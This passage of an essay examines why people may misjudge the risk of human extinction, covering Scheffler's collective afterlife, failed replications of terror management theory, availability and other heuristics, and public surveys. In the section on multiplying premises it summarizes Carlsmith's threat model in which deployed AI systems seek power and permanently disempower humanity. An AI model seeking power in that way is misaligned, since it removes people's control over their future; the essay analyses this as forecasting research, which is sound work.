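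Scheffler then compares this with how people react to their own mortality. Everyone knows they will die. Many people are terrified of it, and many do not expect a personal afterlife, but they still think their work and relationships are worthwhile. If the prospect of humanity's end would undermine that belief and the prospect of their own death does not, then in this respect humanity's survival matters more to them than their own.

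According to *After the Meteor Strike* in the London Review of Books, parents who think of their children may not find this surprising. But Scheffler's claim also covers strangers who are not yet born. It is compatible with what Scheffler, quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, calls "the deep terror that many people feel when contemplating their own deaths". People can fear their own deaths more than the end of humanity even if more of what they value depends on humanity's survival.

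### Denial of extinction after Scheffler

Scheffler's conjecture, if true, could make denial of extinction more likely. If people's work, families and plans depend on humanity continuing, they have a strong reason to want it to continue, and on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, such a wish can influence beliefs when the evidence is ambiguous. Scheffler (2017), in *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, observes that most people take it for granted that humanity will outlast them, at least for a while, and so rarely think about how much this matters. That would fit either denial or an ordinary inference from the fact that humanity has outlasted everyone who has died so far.

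But this is a different argument from the one about imagination. The claim here is that people underestimate the risk of extinction because they want humanity to survive, which would be a motivated bias, rather than because they cannot conceive of extinction. Scheffler's thought experiment even counts against the argument about imagination, since readers can be dismayed by the end of humanity only if they can conceive of it well enough to see what they would lose.

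The wish may also have little effect on people's forecasts. In Scheffler's scenario the end is certain and close, but a person who estimates a 3% risk of extinction by 2100 still expects humanity to survive, and can go on composing or raising children. Lowering the estimate to 1% would give them little reassurance. The motive to deny extinction should be much stronger in someone whose evidence supports an estimate of 60%. A review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also notes that people accept that humanity will not last forever. This does not seem to take away their sense of purpose. Any motivated bias is therefore more likely to affect when they expect humanity to end than whether they expect it to end.

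Another difference between the two kinds of death supports the conclusion that people underestimate the risk of extinction. Seeing others die corrects people's beliefs about their own survival, but nobody has seen another humanity die out. People could therefore be right about their own risk of death and still be wrong about the risk of extinction.

Critics dispute Scheffler's comparison. The asteroid scenario combines two losses, since the person will die and so will everyone who might have come after. People may be able to bear either loss alone but not both, in which case their dismay does not show which loss matters more to them. Testing this would require separating the two, for example by asking people how they would live if they were immortal and everyone else were about to disappear. The conjecture is also a prediction about behaviour, and philosophers' intuitions are weak evidence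 of how most people would react. Some people might give up on cancer research but still enjoy music and their friends.

It is also unclear who has to survive for people to keep their sense of purpose. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that beings who resemble humans and share some of their values and aspirations would be enough, even if they were not biologically human. Scheffler does not think caregiver robots would be enough, according to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*. If Danaher is right, someone who expects worthy successors could accept a high probability of human extinction without losing their sense of purpose, and so would have less reason to deny it than someone who thinks only humans count.

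Another criticism is that humanity's survival matters mainly because it helps people come to terms with their own deaths. A dying teacher may take comfort in the thought that former students will carry on, and extinction would take that comfort away. On this view, a person's own death and human extinction are related but not alike, and the people who most fear their own death would have the strongest motive to believe that humanity will survive.

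## Reminders of death and what they change

If people take comfort in the thought that humanity will outlive them, fear of death gives them a motive to believe that it will. According to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, people hold on to nations, religions and other lasting things partly to keep the fear of death under control. Supporters of the theory have run hundreds of experiments in which they briefly remind people of death and then measure what changes. If a reminder can change people's judgments of other things, it might also change their forecasts of extinction.

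### Terror management theory

The theory builds on *The Denial of Death* (1973), in which the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people do much of what they do to ignore or escape the fact that they will die. It describes a sequence:

1. People want to live, but they know that they will die. Left alone with this knowledge, they would be terrified.
2. When something brings death to mind, they push the thought away, for example by telling themselves that they are healthy and that death is far off. Psychologists call this a proximal defence.
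3. The thought leaves awareness but stays active, so that ideas related to death come to mind more easily than usual.
4. People then affirm their culture's values or their own worth, which is a distal defence. Belonging to something that will outlast them gives them "symbolic immortality".

Worldview defence, the most studied kind of distal defence, means favouring people who support one's cultural values over people who criticise them. Suppose a woman drives past a fatal crash, reminds herself that she is a careful driver and turns on the radio. Ten minutes later she has stopped thinking about the crash, but a caller who insults her country makes her unusually angry. According to the theory, she is reacting partly to the crash without knowing it.

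Her thought about careful driving is a judgment of her own risk, and it could be biased. Her anger at the caller has no obvious connection with death. Reactions like this anger would allow a fear of death to influence opinions on almost any subject, including the future of humanity.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually produce mortality salience, the state of having just been reminded of one's own death, with a short writing task. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), participants described "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", then wrote what they thought would happen to them as they died and once they were dead. A control group answered the same questions about dental pain. Dental pain is also unpleasant, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from thinking about death in particular. In some experiments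 the control group writes about watching television instead, so a difference could come from thinking about anything unpleasant.

Next, a delay, often filled by a mood questionnaire, is supposed to give thoughts of death time to leave awareness. Participants then read one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022), participants rate each essay on five nine-point scales, such as how much they like the author and how far they agree. The researchers subtract the critical essay's average rating from the patriotic essay's. If the difference is 3 points in the death group and 2 in the control group, the reminder has increased worldview defence by one point.

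### From a large effect to almost none

In a much-cited 1994 experiment of this type by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had written about their own death favoured the pro-American author over the anti-American one more strongly than Americans who had written about watching television. Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled the existing experiments in 2010. Sætrevik and Sjåstad give the average effect as d = 0.82, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations between the death and control groups. With an effect that large, the average person in the death group would score higher than about 79% of the control group.

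Selective publication can produce an average like this even if the true effect is small. A typical experiment has had only about 28 people per group, according to figures in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile analysis of the field's statistics. In a study of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.54 standard deviations. If journals publish mostly significant results, the published effects will average more than 0.54 even when the true effect is 0.1.

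Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the 1994 experiment at 21 American laboratories with 2,220 participants. They wanted to know whether replications work better when the original researchers help, so they looked for a finding that was likely to replicate. About half of the labs followed a procedure the team had developed with experts on the theory, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither set of labs found the effect. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, three members of the team, called this "the worst possible outcome", because without an effect they could not tell whether expert help improves replication.

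In the published version, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,550 participants from 17 labs, after exclusions. The effect was g = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17 (g is almost the same measure as d). With an effect of this size, the average person in the death group would score higher than about 53% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Lakens (2022), in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, argues that the interval rules out any effect large enough to matter, although the team had not said in advance how large that would be.

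Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had departed from its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants per group in each lab. They found a significant effect when they kept only the labs that met this requirement. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis accounts for the data than another. The selections that Chatard and colleagues preferred left 225 to 699 participants, too few to favour either hypothesis clearly. With 2,211 participants, the data favoured no effect over a positive effect by about ten to one. Only two of the 45 ways Hoogeveen and colleagues tried of selecting the data favoured an effect, by less than two to one.

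These ratios depend on how large an effect one expects. The main analysis assumed that a real effect would be around 0.4, and the evidence against an effect was weaker under the assumption of a smaller one. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence against effects as large as those psychologists used to report, but weaker evidence against a very small effect. The field's usual experiments would rarely have detected a very small effect, however. An earlier version of the reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), gave estimates from 0.03 to 0.18. An experiment with 28 people per group would detect an effect of 0.18 only about one time in ten.

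Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran two experiments. In the first, 101 psychology students in Norway wrote about death or toothache and later rated essays for and against Norway. The death group preferred the patriotic essay by 2.3 points and the toothache group by 2.4. The students also rated essays on how Norway should respond to terrorism, one of which defended democratic rights. Hostility to outsiders could explain why death reminders would increase patriotism, but not why they would increase support for democratic rights. The reminder had no significant effect on these ratings either. On its own, this experiment is weak evidence because, with about 50 people per group, it would probably have missed a true effect of 0.3.

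The second experiment had 784 American participants, recruited online, and included the usual delay. Participants who wrote about death preferred the patriotic essay by 1.15 points, and those who wrote about toothache preferred it by 1.17. With a sample this large, an effect much above 0.13 is unlikely. The researchers also asked participants how they would divide a lottery prize. They expected those reminded of death to give more to friends and charities so that more people would remember them, but in the larger experiment those participants gave less.

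Other replications have also failed, including several by Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) in *Not so terrifying after all?*. But in the newest large review of the literature, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) conclude that some of the studies detected real effects, though many individual results may be spurious. They applied several corrections for selective publication to between 643 and 825 studies and got conflicting results. They recommend that future replications assume a correlation of 0.18, or a d of about 0.37.

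Replication Index interprets the same statistics more harshly and stresses that every significant result in the literature could be a false positive. That is the upper end of a very wide range, and the best estimate of the share of false positives is 43%. Fifteen of the results are too strong to be explained by chance or selective reporting, though errors or fraud could explain them. But if the typical effect is 0.37, as Chen and colleagues suggest we assume, Many Labs 4 should have found it easily, and the upper end of its interval is only 0.17. Either the typical effect is smaller than 0.37 or something went wrong in the replication.

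### Whether the essay brings death to mind

One possible problem is that the writing task no longer makes people think about death. Rife and colleagues tested this with 3,447 students at 22 labs in 11 countries. After writing about death or dental pain, some students filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be completed in a way related to death. For example, COFF_ _ can become "coffin" or "coffee". Other students made words from jumbled letters. Some began at once, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel.

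Students who had written about death completed, on average, 0.17 more fragments with death words than those who had written about dental pain (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29). The effect was stronger without a delay. Among students who had written about death, those who began the fragment task immediately completed 0.2 more death words than those who read the article first. The word-making task showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

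The essay does bring death to mind, at least slightly. This does not support worldview defence, because Rife and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and the large experiments that did found no clear change. Writing about almost any topic makes related words come to mind more easily, and that alone does not show that it changes people's attitudes.

The effect of the delay is also a problem for the theory. Worldview defence had often appeared only after a delay, which Greenberg and colleagues explained in 1994 by suggesting that people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later. But Rife and colleagues found that thoughts of death are strongest immediately after a reminder. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on their results, calls the 1994 explanation post hoc and the contradiction too serious to ignore. Rife and colleagues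 suggest that future experiments leave out the delay. If worldview defence then appeared, the theory would still need a new account of how it arises, because the current one says that people defend their worldview after thoughts of death have left their awareness.

### Defenders' replies

Studies continue to report the effect. In *Existential threat and responses to emotional displays of ingroup and outgroup members*, for example, a death reminder made people more favourable to their own group and more hostile to another. But the planned sample was only about 25 people in each of four experimental groups, and selective publication distorts the published results of small studies most.

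The psychologist Roy Baumeister defends the effect even though he has disputed the wider claims of terror management theory for over three decades. His laboratory has found the effect more than a dozen times. He and two colleagues examined 36 multi-laboratory replications in social psychology and counted only four clear successes. He suspects that participants in such projects often pay little attention, since the researchers discard a lot of data. In half of the projects, the researchers also did not check whether their procedure had put participants in the intended state of mind.

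If large replications often fail to find real effects, the failure of Many Labs 4 matters less. But large replications would also have a low success rate if many of the original findings were false. Baumeister's own successes carry some weight, and would carry more if other researchers could see all of his laboratory's attempts, including any that failed.

Inattention does not explain the failures very well. In Sætrevik and Sjåstad's online experiment, 98% of participants gave relevant answers to the writing task. Rife and colleagues also collected their data online, and their students did think more about death. They acknowledge that the essay might bring death to mind too weakly to trigger worldview defence. Of the students who started the word-making task immediately after writing about death, only 23% came up with even one death-related word. A stronger reminder, such as a funeral or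 a cancer diagnosis, might therefore have effects that the essay does not. But most of the older positive results came from the same kind of essay, so this explanation works only if the essay affected earlier participants more.

Another reply is that the timing of Many Labs 4 may have affected its result. The team collected its data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, when many Americans may have felt differently about praise of their country. At least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. That is possible, but Sætrevik and Sjåstad collected their data in Norway in 2015 and from Americans in July 2019, and they found no effect on patriotism either.

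### Forecasts of extinction after a reminder of death

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reminders of death change people's estimates of how likely humanity is to go extinct or lose control to successors. Terror management theory does not clearly predict what the result would be.

One prediction is that reminders of death would lower people's estimates of the chance of extinction. Nations, religions, families and books can give people symbolic immortality only if there are people left to remember them. Someone who has just thought about their own death should therefore want more strongly to believe that humanity will last, and this wish might lower their estimate. This would be desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it.

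But worldview defence means holding to the beliefs of one's own culture, and some cultures expect the world to end. A Christian who awaits the Last Judgment might become more confident that it is near. Someone whose friends all expect AI to cause a catastrophe might raise their estimate, while someone from a community that dismisses such fears might lower theirs. If half of a sample moved from 10% to 11% and the other half from 2% to 1%, the average would stay at 6%, and a researcher who compared only averages would miss the bias. To detect it, researchers would have to ask about participants' beliefs before the reminder.

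The reaction might also depend on which values people have in mind at the time. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on this idea and found an effect of 0.34. After correction for selective publication, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. If the idea is right, the same person might give a lower forecast after reading about human resilience and a higher one after reading about the duty to warn others. Defenders of the theory could then explain a change in either direction, so an experiment would test it only if they committed to a prediction beforehand.

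A simpler explanation than terror management is that people who have just written about death may find it easier to think of ways humanity could die out, and so give a higher estimate. This would be a cognitive bias, and Rife and colleagues' results make it more plausible than the motivated ones, since they show that the essay brings death to mind. If ease of recall is responsible, the effect should be strongest immediately after the essay, whereas worldview defence should appear after a delay.

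It is even less clear how reminders of death would affect views of successors. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as humanity's child might find symbolic immortality in being succeeded by it, while someone who thinks humans are unique might find the idea more repellent after a reminder of death. Goldenberg and colleagues reported in 2001 that death reminders made people rate an essay on how humans differ from animals more positively. However, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 volunteers in *Are we truly special and unique?* (2019) and found no evidence of this effect. Even a reliable effect would only show what people like to read about humans, not how likely they think displacement is.

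An experiment on extinction forecasts would face a further difficulty, because the question itself is a reminder of death. Even participants in the control group, who write about dental pain instead of death, would have to think about everyone dying, including themselves if the date is close enough. Writing about death beforehand might then add little, so finding no difference between the groups would not show that fear of death has no influence. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking about a form of displacement in which all humans survive.

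An experiment testing whether reminders of death change forecasts of human extinction would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show which group's forecasts were more accurate, because the reminder might have led people to take seriously a risk they had been ignoring.

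### Collective angst

Some research concerns the survival of groups, which is closer to extinction than an individual's death is. The psychologist Michael Wohl and colleagues use the term collective angst for worry about whether one's group has a future. A French speaker in Quebec, for example, may expect a long life and still worry that the French-speaking community there will disappear. In studies published in 2010, Wohl, Nyla Branscombe and Stephen Reysen found that a threat of extinction to a group increased its members' collective angst and their desire to strengthen the group.

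If people feel about humanity as they do about a nation or a people, the possibility of extinction might lead them to try to prevent it rather than deny it. But wanting to protect a group is different from judging its chances of survival, and these findings do not show whether collective angst raises or lowers forecasts of extinction. Even if a survey found more angst among people with high forecasts, the forecasts could be causing the angst, since someone who has concluded from the evidence that the risk is 10% has good reason to worry.

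Humanity also differs from most groups in having no rival. People often strengthen a nation or a religion against outsiders, but an asteroid is not a rival group. An AI successor might seem like one, so displacement by AI might cause more collective angst than an equally likely asteroid strike. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the two are equally likely and then measuring their angst. To find out whether angst biases forecasts, they would have to make people anxious about humanity's future without giving them new information about the risks. This would be hard, because most ways of making people worry about humanity's survival also give them information about how it might end.

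## Judging an event that has never happened

People with no strong wishes or fears about humanity's future could still misjudge the risk of extinction, because they have no past cases to count and must rely on mental shortcuts. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was the first systematic catalogue of the errors these shortcuts might cause when people judge risks that could end humanity. The experiments it cites concern other subjects, such as floods, share prices and coloured dice, so it is unclear whether the same errors affect forecasts of extinction, and whether they would make those forecasts too high or too low.

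### Availability

People can judge how common something is, such as English words that begin with R, by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) called this the availability heuristic. This often works, because common things are generally easier to recall, but it fails when something else, such as news coverage, makes examples easy to recall.

The best-known evidence comes from research on how people judge the frequency of different causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) traced errors in these judgments partly to disproportionate exposure to some kinds of death. Participants could not correct for this bias even when the researchers told them to avoid it.

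However, people's errors may not be linked to news coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data together with later German and Swiss data on almost the same 41 causes of death. In all three datasets, the media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths. In the American study, for example, a newspaper reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide was more common. But only the American participants overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated quiet ones such as diabetes. Across the three datasets, the evidence against such a bias outweighed the evidence for it by between five and seven to one. People's judgments instead followed how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew. Pachur suggests that people discount media examples because they doubt that these are a good guide.

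Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so the reanalysis does not challenge the other finding of the 1978 study, that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. But the reanalysis does make it harder to predict how availability affects forecasts of extinction. Nobody knows anyone who died in a human extinction, so people who rely on personal experience might put the risk close to zero. Or, lacking that experience, they might rely on news and films and put the risk too high.

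Research on floods supports the first possibility. Many people refuse to buy flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. In a 1962 study that Yudkowsky cites, Kates suggested that people on flood plains treat the largest flood they have recently experienced as the upper limit. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare large flood does enough damage to raise the yearly average.

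The largest disasters in written history each killed tens of millions of people. The Second World War killed about 60 million, less than 1% of the number alive today. Someone who treated such a death toll as the upper limit would dismiss extinction. Yudkowsky concludes that people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one. A supereruption about 75,000 years ago may have left only a few thousand people alive, but nobody remembers it because it happened long before writing.

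A forecaster may instead reason that extinction is unlikely because humanity has survived so far. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that this survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life died out on most planets before intelligent beings evolved, all the beings who wondered about their chances would live on planets where it had survived. Overlooking this is a mistake in reasoning, and vivid examples of past disasters would not correct it.

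### Good stories

Bostrom also suggests that fiction could distort forecasts. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories and neglect dull ones. He calls this good-story bias. He suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no other civilization to replace it, because this would not be much fun to watch, though it may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

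Correcting for this bias would mainly shift probability from exciting causes of extinction to dull ones. Bostrom says only that the correction would "possibly" raise the total probability of extinction. It could also lower the total. Suppose someone gives 3% to a war with robots and 0.1% to all undramatic causes together. If the right figures were 1% and 1%, the total would fall from 3.1% to 2%. The bias might also make displacement seem more likely relative to extinction without successors, because stories about invaders or robots are more entertaining than stories in which nobody replaces us.

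Fiction could lower forecasts too. Yudkowsky points out that in films the world is usually saved. He also complains that journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical precedent. But Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a law article about experiments that might destroy the Earth, argues that politicians fail to control such experiments partly because risks that sound like science fiction are hard to take seriously.

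Bostrom presented good-story bias as a supposition and cited no experiment on it. The Swiss data that Pachur reanalysed come closest to a test. Participants recalled deaths from novels and films as well as from the news, and dramatic deaths were overrepresented among the deaths they recalled. Yet they did not overestimate how common dramatic causes of death are. People can apparently discount fiction when they have their own experience to draw on.

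### Feelings about a risk

Under the affect heuristic, people judge how risky something is by their overall good or bad feeling about it. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were larger also judged the risks to be smaller, although they were told nothing about the risks. The link between judged benefit and judged risk was stronger when people had to answer quickly.

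Financial analysts made a similar error with unfamiliar shares. They expected the shares they thought good to have both low risk and high returns. With familiar shares, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, as economic theory predicts. Knowledge therefore seems to weaken the effect. Yudkowsky reports that his view of AI changed in a similar way. At first he expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and was not worried about it at all. After studying it in detail, he expected about the same benefits as before, but thought the risks were correspondingly harder to deal with.

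If this heuristic affects forecasts of extinction from AI, people who like the technology will underestimate the risk and people who dislike it will overestimate the risk. The average forecast could be about right even if nearly everyone were biased.

People may also discount the risk of extinction because it is too abstract to arouse much feeling. Yudkowsky observes that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer can calmly discuss the end of humanity. But this may only mean that they do not feel how bad extinction would be, which is separate from how likely they think it is; someone can calmly put the risk at 20%. The experiment by Finucane and colleagues does not settle this, because it varied what people knew about a technology and not how abstract the danger was.

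Yudkowsky also suspects, from what he says is only anecdotal observation, that extinction triggers "a different mode of thinking". He has heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive, which is a value judgment rather than a forecast. He adds that people seem to think detailed predictions about the end of the world require no expertise. This would make forecasts careless, but not consistently too high or too low.

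### Detailed scenarios

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. This can lead them into the conjunction fallacy, as it did most students who were asked about Linda the feminist bank teller. Those students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) ruled out this kind of misunderstanding with a bet. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence cannot come up unless the shorter one does, but 65% of the 125 students bet on the longer one, probably because it looks more typical of a mostly green die.

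Experts can make similar errors. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

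No analyst saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's answers were too low, and the second group's may have been reasonable.

The same ambiguity would affect forecasts of extinction. A forecaster might give 2% to "AI causes human extinction by 2100" and 4% to a story in which a company loses control of an AI system that then designs a virus. The 2% could be too low or the 4% too high. Detailed reassurances can also mislead. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses the risk of war with nanotechnology because a UN commission will develop it first and keep it from spreading until a perfect defence exists. Every step has to succeed for humanity to be safe, but the detail makes the plan sound more reliable.

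The conjunction fallacy is easier to reduce than some other biases. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes a replication of the Linda experiment in which 58% of participants made the error. Small incentives reduced this to 33%, and letting participants consult two others lowered it to about 17%. Forecasters who discuss their answers in groups may therefore be less prone to the fallacy than people who answer a survey alone.

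### Listing the ways it could happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death in an accident" and "death in a car crash, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" mean the same thing, but people tend to judge the second as more likely. Breaking a description into its parts is called unpacking. Unpacking the alternative to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

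We should therefore expect people to give a higher probability to extinction "from a pandemic, a nuclear war, AI or any other cause" than to extinction alone, and a lower one when the question lists ways for some people to survive, such as vaccines, bunkers and remote islands. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. A forecast of human extinction is naturally a probability because there is only one humanity.

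Support theory does not establish which description gets the more accurate answer. An experiment that Roy-Stang and Davies describe supports Yudkowsky's view that people underestimate events with several possible causes. Participants could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing red seven times out of seven from a bag that was 90% red. They preferred the second bet, although it wins 48% of the time and the first wins 52%. Still, this preference shows only that they misjudged the difference between the two chances of winning by at least four percentage points.

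A list of causes can also make the total probability too high. Someone who is reluctant to give any cause less than 1% will arrive at almost 10% for ten independent causes, however unlikely each is. This effect grows with the length of the list.

### Multiplying premises

People can also split a single scenario into steps that must all happen, estimate each one and multiply. This guards against the conjunction fallacy but can produce the opposite error. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Each of his six probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

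1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power and outperform humans at tasks that confer it (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still seem attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
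5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for displacement rather than extinction.

The result depends heavily on how willing a person is to state high probabilities. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% give 74%. Someone who is 95% sure of every premise but uncomfortable going above 80% would therefore cut the final answer by almost two thirds. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and notes that if people are reluctant to state high probabilities, adding premises will generally lower the result.

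He also warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. For example, the fifth premise should be judged in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it. Someone who pictures today's world instead may give too low a probability.

The conclusion can also be true even if some of the premises are false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

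To check for these effects, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also restated the premises to describe how things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is unbiased, because he had tried to make the versions consistent and was already used to thinking with the original six premises. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain and keeps his other figures would get about 8%.

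Carlsmith does not conclude that people should stop splitting arguments into steps. An argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and some events require many. The direction of the error may depend on the method. Someone who judges a whole story at once may rate it too likely because it sounds plausible, while someone who multiplies six cautious probabilities may get an estimate that is too low.

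Forecasts of extinction are open to both errors, because extinction has many possible causes and each cause requires several steps. Which error is likely also depends on whether people estimate the chance of catastrophe or the chance of safety. Carlsmith's route to catastrophe requires all six of his premises to be true, so it is blocked if any one of them is false. People who underestimate events that can happen in several ways would therefore underestimate the chance of safety.

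### From dice and floods to extinction

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, and that there should be. He extrapolated his catalogue of biases from research on other subjects. He also suspected that people think about extinction in a different way, and if so, experiments on floods and dice may be a poor guide to how they forecast it. Bostrom had already written that even firm evidence that people misjudge their personal risks would not show that they misjudge existential risks in the same way.

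Seventeen years after Yudkowsky's chapter, Roy-Stang and Davies extended his list and applied it to AI. They chose biases that seemed relevant and dropped those that had less convincing evidence or for which they could not think of meaningful examples. Their examples are mostly hypothetical. In one, a policymaker thinks it more likely that a particular company will develop AI with general human-level abilities than that anyone will, and so writes rules aimed only at that company. They suggest many experiments, including one to test whether people really make this error about AI.

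The same bias can cause errors in either direction. People may overestimate the danger of AI after watching a film about killer robots or seeing frequent headlines about doom, and underestimate it after watching a cheerful film about AI or seeing frequent advertisements about safe products. To predict the error, researchers would need to know what each forecaster has seen and how much that person discounts it.

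Psychologists have named more than 200 biases, according to Roy-Stang and Davies, so a critic can find one to explain away almost any forecast. Yudkowsky warns against this and advises critics to look for factual errors first. He points out that estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

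## What the public believes about extinction and how it weighs it

Since Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, psychologists have begun asking the public directly about human extinction. Most people say that extinction this century is at least 1% likely and that it would be bad, yet when they have to choose, they rank preventing it below healthcare and education. They may fail to grasp how much would be lost, but they may also have other values, doubt that anything would help, or not firmly believe the probabilities they give.

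### Estimates of extinction this century

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues ran five online studies for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In July 2022 they asked 185 Americans for the percent chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 20% because a minority gave very high answers. Almost three quarters said 1% or more. In March 2024 the median answer among another 251 Americans was also 5%.

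The researchers expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology. Instead, the median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. The two countries' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), with means of 22.5% and 20.1%, but a real difference could easily go undetected in samples this small. The Chinese version of the question also differed slightly, asking about "this century", which had only about 78 years left.

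These estimates suggest that people can believe humanity could end. The American median is close to the 6% that a panel of experts gave. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues mention, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. This is consistent with a median of 5%, because someone who puts the risk at 5% still thinks that humanity will probably survive the century.

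The numbers may not reflect firm beliefs, however. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. These figures are fairly consistent, since a constant risk of 5% per century adds up to about 23% over 500 years, but everyone answered all three questions and could have adjusted one answer to fit another. In the comments, 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about the subject. Even so, the median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 on a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure").

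A reader of the survey suggested that people could be confident in their answers even if the numbers mean little. Someone who feels sure that extinction is very unlikely may type 1% because it seems like the bottom of the scale, even if they would accept an expert's figure of one in a million. Earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg suggest that such numbers are unstable. The same question about the next 50 years produced a median of 1% in one sample of more than 200 people and 0.00001% in another. Estimates also fall sharply when people answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

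### The probability that would make extinction the top priority

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. 71% of the American participants and 64% of the Chinese participants gave a probability higher than their own estimate of the chance of extinction, so by their own standard it was not likely enough for its prevention to be the highest priority.

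Yet 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Given both percentages, at least 34% of those surveyed must have contradicted themselves, by saying both that preventing extinction should already come first and that extinction would have to be more likely before it did.

People readily agree that extinction matters when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. In the March 2024 study, participants ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The ranks varied more than they would have if everyone had placed extinction at random, so many people must have put it near the top or near the bottom.

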